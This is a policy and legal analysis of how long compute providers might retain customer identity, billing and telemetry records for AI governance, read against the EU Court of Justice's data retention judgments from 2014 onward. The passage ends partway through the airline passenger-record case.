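# How long to keep compute customer records, and what the EU data retention rulings imply

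## Compute customer records and the question of how long to keep them

Compute providers give customers access to computing hardware, usually through the cloud. They include large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda that specialise in renting out AI chips. Every provider keeps some records of its customers, at least for billing. Researchers and governments are interested in these records because they can help show, after the fact, who trained a large AI model and roughly how much computing it took. There is no agreement on how long providers should keep them. Investigators who start late need old records, but customers have good reasons to want them deleted. The question is harder in the European Union because in 2014 and 2016 the Court of Justice rejected laws that made telecom companies store data on all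 their users.

An AI model learns from data in a computation called a training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Its size is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as adding two numbers, that the chips carry out. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run brings legal duties. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10^26 FLOP. Very few customers spend enough to rent the chips for such a run, which would cost $350 million or more according to *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department.

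Governments want to know who compute providers' customers are, partly for safety. Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that more computation typically yields a more capable model, so the heaviest users of compute are the developers most likely to produce a model that could help someone design a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. If a government knows who these developers are, it can question them early.

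Export control is the other motive. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The US Commerce Department announced a rule against this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator can hardly follow such a rule without knowing who owns its customers and how much compute each has rented.

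### What providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the data providers hold. It draws on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of six of them, large and small. It sorts the data into five categories, two of which cover technical measurements of running machines, one at the node level (a single computer, often with several AI chips) and one at the cluster level (a group of linked nodes). Combining those two leaves four classes of record.

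| Class of record | Category in Heim and colleagues | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Customer information | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Billing-related technical information | Hardware configuration, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
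| Telemetry | Cluster-level information | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Telemetry | Node-level information | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload content | Workload-level information | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not arise |

Providers collect most of this data for ordinary commercial reasons. They use it to bill customers, market new services, keep machines running well and catch fraud, and they need some of it to meet legal duties such as financial record keeping. They also share records with other companies for fraud prevention and credit checks, with outside vendors for marketing, and with governments that make an enforceable request.

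Identity records include much more than a name and an address. Heim and colleagues list government identity documents, bank account details, tax identifiers, login locations, devices, and web cookies that describe sites users visited earlier. Billing records are narrower and more reliable. Whether a provider charges for machines by the second or hour or reserves them for a customer for days or months, it has to know which hardware the customer had and for how long. From this it can work out the most FLOP the customer could have used. The bill alone doesn't show whether the customer used them for one big training run, many small ones, or running a finished model for the public.

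Telemetry helps tell these uses apart. During training, many chips keep exchanging data with one another but send little to the outside world. A model that serves the public sends a steady flow of traffic to many outside addresses, and the load may dip at night while its users sleep. In six interviews with Heim and colleagues between October 2023 and February 2024, providers reported that they often already collect such measurements to understand workloads and tune their services. Even when a customer rents the bare machine and installs all the software, the provider can still observe some of this activity because it controls the network.

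Providers typically cannot inspect or retain workload content, meaning a customer's code and data, and some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware blocks the provider's access to it. A duty to keep workload content would therefore require providers to collect something new. They already have identity and billing records and much of the telemetry, so the only question for those is when to delete them.

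The table also shows a weakness in the records as evidence. A billing record can establish how many chips an account used and for how many hours, and the customer could hardly have faked that. But the link from the account to a person or company rests on identity records, which a determined customer can fake. An investigator therefore needs both classes of record, with the link between them intact.

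### What the proposals ask providers to keep

Heim and colleagues separate record keeping from reporting. In record keeping, a provider holds the records itself and gives them to a government only when legally required to, for example by a warrant. Reporting means sending information without waiting for a request, which they consider appropriate in some cases, such as when a customer undertakes a very large training run.

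The paper gives three purposes for record keeping, and their storage requirements are quite different. One is to give governments visibility into how much compute AI development uses and which sectors get it. Aggregated and anonymised figures are enough for this, so a provider could delete customers' names once it had compiled the statistics. Another is to link compute use to real people and companies, so that a provider can check whether a customer holds any necessary certification or is under sanctions. This requires accurate records while the customer is renting, but not obviously for years afterwards.

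The remaining purpose is attribution after an incident. If an AI system malfunctions and causes injury or financial loss, records of its development can help trace the fault and identify those responsible. Heim and colleagues think this is especially important where the use may have been unlawful, because the developer may not have kept adequate records. Attribution needs old records about named customers more clearly than the other purposes do, and most of the case for a long retention period depends on it.

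Egan and Heim are more specific about content. They take their model from banking, where "know your customer" rules oblige a bank to establish whom it is dealing with. For a customer above the compute threshold, their list of possible requirements includes:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, with its directors, senior managers and board members;
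- for key personnel and every beneficial owner (someone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it), the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number;
- a general statement of what the compute is for and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it;
- high-level monitoring of use, to notice when it departs from the stated purpose;
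- a record of each decision to provide or deny above-threshold compute.

Few customers would face the full checks. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models in 2023, with the number growing as training runs grew. But some monitoring has to cover smaller customers too, because a provider cannot know that a customer is nearing the threshold unless it has been adding up that customer's chip-hours all along. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In their comment to the Commerce Department, they also asked for figures every six months on the compute going to each region, and for providers to share information on customers approaching the threshold. They were worried about "structuring", a term from money laundering, in which a customer splits a large job across several providers so that no single piece attracts attention. A small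 account may therefore be one piece of a large training run, which gives investigators a reason to want small customers' records as well, even though the scheme is meant for a few large ones.

Neither *Governing Through the Cloud* nor the know-your-customer paper proposes a retention period. Heim and colleagues note that providers typically keep records "for as long as necessary" to meet regulations or serve their own business, and they call for careful legislation on maintaining "relevant records" that considers privacy and the burden on companies. Egan and Heim want records of provision and denial to be available for investigations but do not say for how many years. This gap matters because a provider could claim to keep records for as long as necessary whether it destroyed them all a month after the last invoice or never destroyed any.

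Heim and colleagues cite mandatory record keeping in finance and telecommunications as a precedent, and their telecommunications example is the UK's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*. Section 1 of that Act let a minister order a telecom operator to retain communications data for up to 12 months if the minister considered this necessary and proportionate. The Act's official explanatory notes describe communications data as "the context not the content of a communication", meaning who communicated with whom, when and from where. The comparison is appealing because identity and billing records likewise give the context of a computation but not its content. However, section 1 was at issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), the second of the two judgments against general telecom retention, and it lapsed at the end of 2016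 under the Act's own terms.

### Periods, starting events and preservation orders

A retention period is the minimum time a provider must keep a record or the maximum time it may keep one, and a law can set both. The period starts with an event, such as the creation of the record or the closing of the account. In the British Act, for instance, the 12 months ran from a day that ministers were to set by regulation for each kind of data.

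A law can also tie the retention period to a purpose instead of setting a number of months. The EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in its 2016 judgment, requires telecom companies to erase traffic data or make them anonymous once they are no longer needed for the transmission. The companies may still process the data needed for billing until the period for challenging the bill or pursuing payment ends.

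A deletion schedule specifies when the provider reduces, separates or destroys each class of record, and what can suspend these steps. A preservation order, also known as a quick freeze, can suspend them by requiring the provider to stop deleting specified data that already exist.

Suppose a company opens an account on 3 January 2027, rents a thousand chips for the month of March, and closes the account on 30 June. The provider deletes every record 12 months after creating it, so it deletes the names of the company and its owners on 3 January 2028. It logged the chip-hours under an account number, and keeps those records until March 2028. If an investigator obtains a preservation order in February 2028, the provider will still have the chip-hours but will no longer know which company used them. If the same 12 months ran from the closing of the account, the provider would keep both records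 until the end of June 2028.

People dispute how long such periods should be because deleting records removes evidence, while storing them exposes customers. A harmful model may be discovered long after its training run, and a preservation order cannot recover records the provider has already deleted. But stored records can leak or be used for purposes that nobody mentioned when the provider collected them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers do succeed against compute providers, and report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Telemetry can be sensitive even without names, because some measurements of a running machine risk revealing details of the customer's data.

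One response to the privacy concern is that frontier AI involves few corporations, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals while typically placing fewer limits on data about companies. This is a fair point about a large AI developer's chip-hours, but it applies much less to the home addresses and birth dates of the developer's owners, and less still to the individuals and small firms among a provider's customers. An investigator would have little use for most of these smaller customers' records, but may not be able to tell in advance which small account will turn out to have been part of a large training run.

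## The 2014 and 2016 judgments against general telecom retention

European governments faced the same problem with telephone and internet records. The police cannot tell in advance which callers will be connected with a serious crime, so several countries made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls for a time. In 2006 the EU required all its members to do this. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) declared the EU law invalid in 2014, and in 2016 it held that national laws of the same kind conflict with EU law.

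The records at issue are traffic and location data, which describe the context of communications but not their content. A law requires general retention, which the Court calls "general and indiscriminate", if companies must keep such data on all users without any link to a suspicion or threat. Targeted retention covers only persons, places or periods that meet objective criteria.

### What Directive 2006/24 required

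The European Union's *Directive 2006/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually known as the Data Retention Directive, required member states to pass national laws making telecom and internet companies keep certain data for the investigation of serious crime. Each state could define serious crime for itself. According to the preamble, the EU adopted the directive because governments had called for common measures after the London attacks of July 2005, and because differences between national retention laws were an obstacle to companies working across borders. Ireland and Slovakia voted against it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the final act, *Electronic communications* (2006).

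Article 5 listed the data that companies had to keep:

- the number or user ID from which a communication came, with the subscriber's name and address;
- the number called or the intended recipient of an email or internet call, including any number to which the call was forwarded;
- the date, time and duration, and for internet access the log-in and log-off times and the IP address;
- the type of service;
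- the identifiers of the phones and SIM cards at both ends of a mobile call;
- the mobile network cell in which a call began.

Companies had to keep only data they already generated or processed to provide the service, and nothing that revealed the content of communications. The duty covered data about organisations as well as individuals, and it included unanswered calls if the company logged them.

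Article 6 required each state to choose a retention period of between six months and two years from the date of the communication. These limits applied to everything on the list, so no state could let companies delete the record of an unanswered call after a month, even if the police had little use for it. Article 7 required companies to destroy the data at the end of the period, except data that the authorities had accessed and preserved. Article 4 left the rules on access almost entirely to the states.

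### Digital Rights Ireland (2014)

Two national courts asked the CJEU whether the directive was valid. In Ireland, the company Digital Rights Ireland had sued the state in August 2006 over the records of a mobile phone it had registered that June. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 other applicants were challenging the national law that implemented the directive. The CJEU decided the two cases, C-293/12 and C-594/12, together on 8 April 2014.

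In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU measured the Data Retention Directive against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 52(1) sets the proportionality test for limiting these rights: a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. The judgment works through this test in order.

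The Court held that storing the data interferes with private life even if no official ever looks at them (paragraph 34), and that access by the authorities is a further interference (paragraph 35). It makes no difference whether the information is sensitive or whether anyone has suffered inconvenience (paragraph 33). The Court called this interference "particularly serious". Taken together, the data can reveal a person's daily habits, movements and social circle, and people who are never told about the storage may feel under constant surveillance (paragraphs 27 and 37). Because the interference was serious, the Court reviewed the legislature's choices strictly (paragraph 48).

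The directive passed the next three steps of the Court's analysis. It left the essence of the rights intact because it excluded the content of communications and contained some principles of data security (paragraphs 39 and 40). Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim (paragraphs 41 to 44). Retention was suitable for that aim because it gave authorities additional ways to investigate crimes. The applicants objected that criminals could communicate anonymously, but the Court replied that this made retention less effective, not unsuitable (paragraphs 49 and 50).

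The directive failed the necessity test. An aim of the utmost importance does not by itself make a measure necessary (paragraph 51). Limits on data protection must go no further than is strictly necessary, and the law must contain clear rules and minimum safeguards against abuse (paragraphs 52 and 54). The Court found fault with the directive's coverage, access rules, retention period and security provisions.

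**Coverage.** The directive applied to all users and all common means of electronic communication, and so interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population" (paragraph 56). It covered people for whom there was no evidence of even a remote link to serious crime, and made no exception for communications protected by professional secrecy, such as a lawyer's (paragraph 58). It did not require the data to relate to a threat to public security, or limit retention to a particular period, area or circle of people (paragraph 59).

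The directive contained no objective criterion for deciding which offences were serious enough to justify access to the retained data (paragraph 60). It set no conditions or procedures of its own for access, and did not limit the number of officials who could see the data. "Above all", the Court said, it did not require a court or an independent body to review requests before the authorities received data (paragraphs 61 and 62).

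**Retention period.** In paragraph 63 the Court objected that the directive set a six-month minimum for all data, without distinguishing between categories of data by their possible usefulness for fighting serious crime, or between the persons concerned. In paragraph 64 it objected that states could choose any period from six to 24 months without having to base the choice on objective criteria that would limit it to what was strictly necessary.

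The Court objected to the way the directive set the retention period. It did not hold that 24 months was too long or that six months was acceptable. On this reasoning, a uniform period can be challenged even if it is fairly short, because some of the data may stop being useful well before it ends.

In December 2013, Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón proposed a one-year limit in a public opinion that advised the Court but did not bind it. His opinion, the CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland and Seitlinger and Others*, distinguishes periods "measured in months" from periods "measured in years". He reasoned that people experience the last few months as part of their present life and earlier years as memory, so recording each needs its own justification. He admitted that this was subjective. He also accepted that criminals prepare some offences long in advance, but no argument had convinced him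 of a need to keep data for more than one year (point 149). He thought a longer period required a specific need, even if it would be preferable for fighting crime (point 143). The Court adopted neither his one-year limit nor his distinction, so a lawyer can cite the opinion, but not the judgment, as authority for a 12-month ceiling.

**Security and destruction.** The directive had no security rules suited to such a large and sensitive body of data, and it allowed companies to consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data (paragraphs 66 and 67). Companies could also store the data outside the EU, where an independent EU authority could not fully supervise it (paragraph 68). The Court also found that the directive did not ensure "irreversible destruction" at the end of the retention period (paragraph 67). Article 7 did require companies to destroy the data, and the Court did not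 explain why this fell short. Apparently, an instruction to destroy data is not enough without a standard for how to do it.

The Court concluded in paragraph 69 that the legislature had exceeded the limits of proportionality. Cruz Villalón had proposed keeping the directive in force while the legislature fixed it, but the Court declared it invalid. SCL's *Data Retention Directive Declared Invalid* (2014), a note for technology lawyers, pointed out that the invalidity applied from the date the directive came into force and might also invalidate the national laws based on it.

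### The Swedish and British laws

The judgment did not automatically end those national laws. On 9 April 2014, the day after the judgment, the Swedish telecom company Tele2 Sverige told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data and erase what it had. The police complained. An expert appointed by the justice minister then concluded that the Swedish law was compatible with EU law, because the Court had not condemned general retention as a matter of principle. The regulator ordered Tele2 to resume retaining data by 25 July, and Tele2 challenged the order in court.

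Swedish law required companies to retain essentially the same data as the directive did. They had to keep the data for six months from the end of the communication, the shortest period the directive allowed, and then erase them immediately. The rules on access were less strict, since the police, the security service and customs could collect data for intelligence work on their own director's decision, without prior review by a court. Law enforcement authorities could also demand subscription data for any suspected offence, serious or not.

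Under Britain's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, a minister's retention notice could cover all communications data. The permitted purposes included national security and crime, but also public health and tax collection. Officials could usually obtain the data without court approval.

The regulations under the Act defined the retention period more carefully. For data on a communication, the maximum of 12 months began on the day of the communication. For subscriber data, such as a name and address, it began on the day the customer left the service, or on the day the data changed if that came earlier. If a notice used the full 12 months for both, the company would keep the name linked to a call at least as long as the record of the call. The company then had to delete the data at least once a month, in a way that made access impossible, and the Information Commissioner had to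 audit whether it did.

Tom Watson, Peter Brice and Geoffrey Lewis challenged the Act, and the High Court ruled in their favour in July 2015. It found section 1 incompatible with the Charter because there were no clear rules on access and no prior review by a court or independent body. The Court of Appeal was less sure that the 2014 judgment bound national laws in this way, and referred the question to the CJEU. By then, courts in six other member states had struck down national retention laws.

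The CJEU decided the Swedish and British cases, C-203/15 and C-698/15, together on 21 December 2016. It left it to the national courts to apply its answers to their own laws (paragraph 124). The British Act was about to lapse, but its successor, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, was already law. SCL's *CJEU Ruling in Data Retention Cases* (2016) warned on the day of the judgment that parts of the new Act might also be incompatible with EU law.

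### Tele2 Sverige and Watson (2016)

The Court first had to decide whether EU law applied. With the Data Retention Directive gone, the relevant law was the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which covers privacy in electronic communications. It generally forbids anyone other than users to store traffic data without the users' consent, but Article 15(1) lets states make exceptions for purposes such as national security and fighting crime. Article 1(3) excludes the state's own activities in criminal law and security from the directive. The Czech government argued that retention laws fell outside the directive because their only aim was to fight crime. The British government argued that the directive covered data retention but not police access.

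The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments. Article 15(1) permits retention laws only under certain conditions, and it would have no purpose if the directive did not cover those laws (paragraph 73). Retention laws also govern what private companies do with personal data (paragraphs 74 and 75). The directive also covers access rules, because a company has to process data to hand them over, and companies retain the data only so that the authorities can access them when necessary (paragraphs 78 and 79). Because Article 15(1) is an exception, states cannot use it to make storage the rule (paragraph 89).

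The Court then applied the proportionality test to a law like Sweden's. It repeated that the interference was particularly serious, and added that a profile built from traffic and location data is "no less sensitive" than the content of communications (paragraphs 99 and 100). Retention could also affect how freely people use phones and the internet, and so affect their freedom of expression under Article 11 of the Charter (paragraph 101). Only the fight against serious crime could justify interference this serious (paragraph 102), and even that could not justify general retention (paragraph 103).

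The reasons resemble those in the 2014 judgment. The law made retention the rule, although the ePrivacy Directive requires it to be the exception (paragraph 104). It covered everyone, including people with no link to serious crime and people under a duty of professional secrecy (paragraph 105), and it required no relationship between the data and a threat to public security (paragraph 106). The law therefore went beyond what was strictly necessary (paragraph 107).

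States may still adopt targeted retention as a preventive measure against serious crime. The law must limit the categories of data, the means of communication, the persons concerned and the retention period to what is strictly necessary (paragraph 108). Objective criteria must connect the data with the aim and narrow the group of people affected in practice (paragraph 110). The law must also rest on objective evidence that identifies a "public" whose data are likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime. For example, a state may choose an area where evidence indicates a high risk that people will prepare or commit such crimes (paragraph 111), so it doesn't need to identify an individual suspect first.

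The conditions on access are more detailed than in 2014:

- Within criminal matters, the authorities may use the data only to fight serious crime (paragraph 115).
- The law must set out conditions and procedures for access, and cannot merely name a permitted purpose (paragraph 118).
- As a rule, the authorities may see only the data of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. In particular situations, such as a terrorist threat to vital national security interests, they may also see other people's data if objective evidence shows that these could help in a specific case (paragraph 119).
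- A court or independent administrative body must review each reasoned request beforehand, except in urgent cases (paragraph 120).
- The authorities must notify the people affected once this can no longer jeopardise the investigation (paragraph 121).

Paragraph 122 of the judgment in *Tele2 Sverige and Others* requires a particularly high level of security, storage within the EU, and irreversible destruction at the end of the retention period. An independent authority must check compliance (paragraph 123). The destruction requirement covers data held by the companies. In the same case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe (2016) wanted the same duty for authorities that had obtained copies (point 243).

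### Whose data, for how long, and who may see them

The most contested issue in 2016 was whether good safeguards could make general retention lawful. Most of the governments and other parties that submitted observations thought so, and Saugmandsgaard Øe agreed. He noted that the 2014 judgment had reached its conclusion only after examining coverage, access, the retention period and security, and he reasoned that the Court would not have needed to examine the last three if coverage alone had been decisive (point 201). In his view, a state could keep everyone's data if its courts found that no less intrusive measure was equally effective, if strict rules governed access, duration and security, and if the benefits outweighed the risks to society.

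The Court did not adopt this reading of the 2014 judgment, though it was a reasonable one. It found general retention unlawful in paragraph 107, before considering any access rules. The Swedish court had asked whether access rules, security and a six-month retention period could make the law valid if general retention was otherwise unlawful. The Court replied in paragraph 113 that questions about access arise whether retention is general or targeted. Strict access rules are therefore required in addition to a limit on whose data companies keep, and cannot replace that limit.

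A short retention period cannot make up for it either, as the Swedish law shows. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a 2026 European Parliament briefing by Mildebrath and González Vidal, reports that some national authorities have still considered their laws targeted merely because they limit the retention period. The briefing cites the view of Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, that such limits do not count as targeting in the Court's sense.

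Suppose a law makes companies keep everyone's call records for one week and lets a judge release them only in murder cases. Despite the short period and strict access, the law fails because it covers everyone. Suppose another law covers only the members of a suspected trafficking network, but makes companies keep their records for five years and lets any police officer read them. Its coverage may be lawful, but the state would have to show why five years is strictly necessary, and even if it did, the access rule would fail.

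The German government had argued that the safeguards should work like communicating vessels, so that a state that was lenient on access, for instance, could compensate by being stricter on duration and security. Saugmandsgaard Øe rejected this with an example. A country might limit access to terrorism cases and keep the data for only three months, but not require encrypted storage on its own territory. This would expose its whole population to a significant risk of unlawful access to their data (point 225). The judgment is in line with his opinion here, since it treats the main conditions on access and storage as separate requirements (paragraph 125).

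### The objection that nobody can know in advance

Fifteen governments submitted observations in the 2016 case, and several argued that it is difficult or impossible to determine beforehand which data will matter. The French government said that general retention lets investigators "examine the past". Once the police have identified a suspect, they can monitor future communications, but they need stored records to see whom the suspect called earlier. France reported that such records had helped identify the perpetrators of the 2015 terrorist attacks and their accomplices. The European Commission had already argued in 2005, when it proposed the Data Retention Directive, that preservation orders could not replace retention because investigators often need old records to identify suspects. Estonia added that if a law covers only certain areas or services, criminals can move to others.

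The Court accepted part of this. In 2014 it called retained data a valuable tool for investigations (paragraph 49), and in 2016 it acknowledged that the fight against serious crime may depend heavily on modern investigation techniques (paragraph 103). But it held that usefulness, however great, does not make general retention necessary. It also offered targeted retention as an alternative, which requires a state to predict only which groups or places are likely to matter.

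That alternative only partly meets the objection, because it doesn't help with an offender who belongs to no such group and lives in no such place, and the judgment provides no other way to recover that person's old records. The disagreement is about what "necessary" means. For Saugmandsgaard Øe, a measure is necessary if no less intrusive measure would work equally well (point 185). On that definition, the case for general retention is strong whenever investigators need the past records of people nobody suspected. He left it to national courts to compare general retention with less intrusive measures, while noting that several studies had questioned whether it was necessary at all (point 209). The Court instead required a connection between each group of people whose data companies keep and the aim of the retention. EU law therefore protects most people's data from retention, even though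 some evidence will be missing when the police look for it.

In a 2025 survey by the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments meet, the 15 states that answered considered targeted retention insufficient, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath's *Towards new EU data retention rules*. Estonia has called it technically impractical. The EU has had no common retention law since 2014, though later rulings have allowed general retention in some circumstances.

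### Tests for drafting a retention rule

The judgments concern telecom data, and whether they also govern cloud customer records is a separate question. But anyone drafting a retention rule can use the tests in the table below. The last two columns give the relevant paragraphs of each judgment.

| Subject | Test | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Is the aim serious enough to justify this degree of interference? | 41–44, 51, 60 | 90, 102–103 |
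| Clarity | Does the law itself state the scope of the duty and the safeguards in clear and precise terms? | 54, 65 | 109, 117 |
| Persons | Do objective criteria connect the people covered with the aim, and do they narrow the group in practice? | 57–59 | 105–106, 110–111 |
| Data | Does the duty cover only the categories of data that the aim strictly requires? | – | 108 |
| Retention period: differences | Does the period vary with the usefulness of each category of data and with the persons concerned? | 63 | – |
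| Retention period: reasons | Do objective criteria show why the period is no longer than strictly necessary? | 64 | 108 |
| Access | Do conditions in the law restrict who may see the data and why, and does a court or independent body review requests first? | 60–62 | 115–120 |
| Notification | Do the authorities inform the people affected once this is safe for the investigation? | – | 121 |
| Security | Do the protections match the quantity and sensitivity of the data, and do the data stay in the EU? | 66–68 | 122 |
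| Destruction | Does the law ensure irreversible destruction when the period ends? | 67 | 122 |
| Supervision | Does an independent authority check compliance? | 68 | 123 |

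## What the EU Court has allowed since 2016

After the 2016 judgment, states could require telecom companies to store traffic and location data for criminal investigations only if the retention was targeted. Many governments found this unworkable, and national courts kept sending retention cases to the CJEU. The Court has since upheld its ban on general retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, but it now allows general retention of some less revealing data. It also allows general retention of traffic and location data while a state faces a serious threat to its national security. How long companies may keep a record depends on what the record reveals and why the state wants it.

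### How the Court ranks purposes and data

In an early case, *Ministerio Fiscal* (C-207/16), decided in 2018, the police wanted to know who owned the SIM cards used in a stolen phone. According to *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), the Court held that only serious crime can justify a serious interference with privacy, but ordinary crime can justify a lesser one, such as giving the police a name and address.

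On 6 October 2020 the Court turned this into a general scheme in a judgment on three cases (C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18), usually called *La Quadrature du Net I*. National security ranks highest because it concerns activities, such as terrorism, that could destabilise the state. Serious crime and serious threats to public security come next, and crime in general comes last.

The table shows what a state may require under this scheme. The paragraph numbers refer to *SpaceNet* (C-793/19 and C-794/19), a judgment of 20 September 2022 in which the CJEU restated the rules from 2020.

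| Data | Whose data | Purpose | How long | Main conditions | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's | National security, when a serious threat is genuine and present or foreseeable | As long as strictly necessary; the state may extend the period if the threat persists | A court or independent body reviews the order, and its decision binds the government | 72 |
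| Traffic and location data | Persons or places that meet objective criteria | Serious crime, serious threats to public security | As long as strictly necessary; the state may extend the period | The criteria must not discriminate | 75, 105–112 |
| IP addresses of the users' own connections | Everyone's | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | As long as strictly necessary | Strict limits on use, especially on tracking people online | 75, 100–103 |
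| Civil identity data, such as names and addresses | Everyone's | Crime in general, and the higher purposes | No specific time limit | Clear rules and safeguards against abuse | 75, 97–99 |
| Traffic and location data under a preservation order | Data that the company already holds and the order specifies | Serious crime, national security | The period set in the order | A court can review the order | 75, 114–116 |

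In its list of permitted measures, the Court attached a time limit to every measure except the retention of identity data. A CJEU press release on the 2020 judgment confirms that this was deliberate, since it describes such retention as "not subject to a specific time limit". The law therefore does not have to fix a number of months or years, but that does not mean companies may keep names forever. Paragraph 75 of *SpaceNet* requires clear and precise rules and effective safeguards for every measure on the list.

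The Court treats identity data more leniently because a name and address show who a customer is, but not whom the customer called or where. It also said that EU law does not prevent a rule requiring shops that sell prepaid SIM cards to check buyers' official documents, register their identity and give the authorities access to it (paragraph 99). Such a rule resembles the know-your-customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for compute providers, although they wanted considerably more information.

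IP addresses are more sensitive. They can be used to trace a user's whole path through the internet, so the Court classed their general retention as a serious interference (paragraphs 79 and 100). It still allowed this retention because an IP address may be the only way to identify who committed an offence online. The Court acknowledged that the rule would cover people with no apparent connection to any crime (paragraph 101). In 2016 it had rejected a similar argument for the general retention of call records. The difference seems to be that an IP address is a single type of data, without which some investigations could not start.

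### National security as an exception

The exception for national security lets a state order general retention of the same data that the Court protected in 2014 and 2016, so it matters what counts as a threat. In *SpaceNet* the European Commission proposed treating particularly serious crime in the same way. The Court refused, because there is always some risk of serious crime, whereas a threat to national security requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances" (paragraphs 92 to 94). If the general risk of crime were enough, states could renew the retention order indefinitely.

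France has come close to doing this. Its public prosecutor has affirmed a terrorist threat continuously since 1994, and French companies keep traffic and location data on that basis. Mildebrath and González Vidal report in their 2026 briefing that the legal scholar L. M. Landerer accuses France of "creatively exploiting" the exception, while the country's highest administrative and criminal courts consider the practice legitimate. Landerer's argument is more persuasive if a threat that has lasted three decades looks more like the permanent risk that the Court described in paragraph 93. But the Court also allowed extensions while a threat persists, without setting a maximum number, and France can cite real attacks during this period.

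Authorities may use retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping them or for a more important one. A government can use records kept to fight serious crime to protect national security, but not the reverse. Mildebrath and González Vidal point out that French law appears to get around this by letting investigators issue a preservation order for data that companies hold only for national security, then use the data in a criminal case.

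### Short retention periods in *SpaceNet*

Germany had tried to make general retention acceptable by shortening it. Its telecom law required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks, compared with six months under the Swedish law the Court examined in 2016. The law did not cover email or the websites people visited. The rules had been on hold since 2017, according to eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*, but the Federal Administrative Court wanted to know whether keeping less data for shorter periods made them lawful.

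The Court held that they did not. It agreed that the length of the period matters, because the ePrivacy Directive requires retention to be for a limited time (paragraph 85). But retention is serious "regardless of the length of the retention period" if the data as a whole allow precise conclusions about someone's private life (paragraph 88). Ten weeks of call data and four weeks of location data are enough to allow such conclusions (paragraph 90).

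In paragraph 89, the Court judges the seriousness of retention by the risk that a category of data generally carries, whatever a particular person's records contain. Its reason is that nobody can know what a set of records reveals until someone has looked at it, and by then the company has already stored it. Germany therefore could not have defended retention by arguing that most people's records for a few weeks are dull.

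The other German limits did not change the result either. The law exempted certain social and religious organisations, but only 1,300 were on the register, and companies still had to keep the data of lawyers, doctors and journalists (paragraph 82). As in 2016, strict rules on access could not make up for general retention (paragraph 91). Robinson (2023) also concluded from the case law that general retention remains unlawful even when a state strictly limits the retention period, the kinds of data and access to them.

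Several governments, including France's, argued that only general retention works in practice. The Court replied that some of them understood the alternatives too narrowly. It relied on *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (C-140/20), an Irish case it decided in April 2022. A state does not need to know in advance who will commit a crime or where (paragraph 104). It can target people who are under investigation, or who have a conviction for a serious crime and a high risk of reoffending. It can also target areas by their average crime rate, or busy and strategic places such as airports and stations, and keep the data of everyone who uses a phone there (paragraphs 107 to 110).

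This makes targeted retention considerably broader than it looked in 2016. States may also use criteria other than persons and places, as long as the criteria establish at least an indirect connection with serious crime and do not bring back general retention (paragraph 112). The Court left it to legislatures to find such criteria. Any difficulty in defining them does not justify keeping everyone's data (paragraph 113).

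### Six months for every passenger, but not five years

Three months before *SpaceNet*, the Court had accepted a much longer retention period for airline booking data. A 2016 EU directive makes airlines send this data, known as passenger name records, to a government unit in the country where a flight lands or departs. The unit keeps the data for five years from the transfer. After six months it masks the details that identify the passenger, and it can unmask them only with the approval of a court or another competent authority.

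The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. The CJEU (2022) upheld the directive in its judgment of 21 June 2022 (C-817/19), but only by reading it narrowly. It ruled that a state cannot apply the five-year period to all passengers without distinction.

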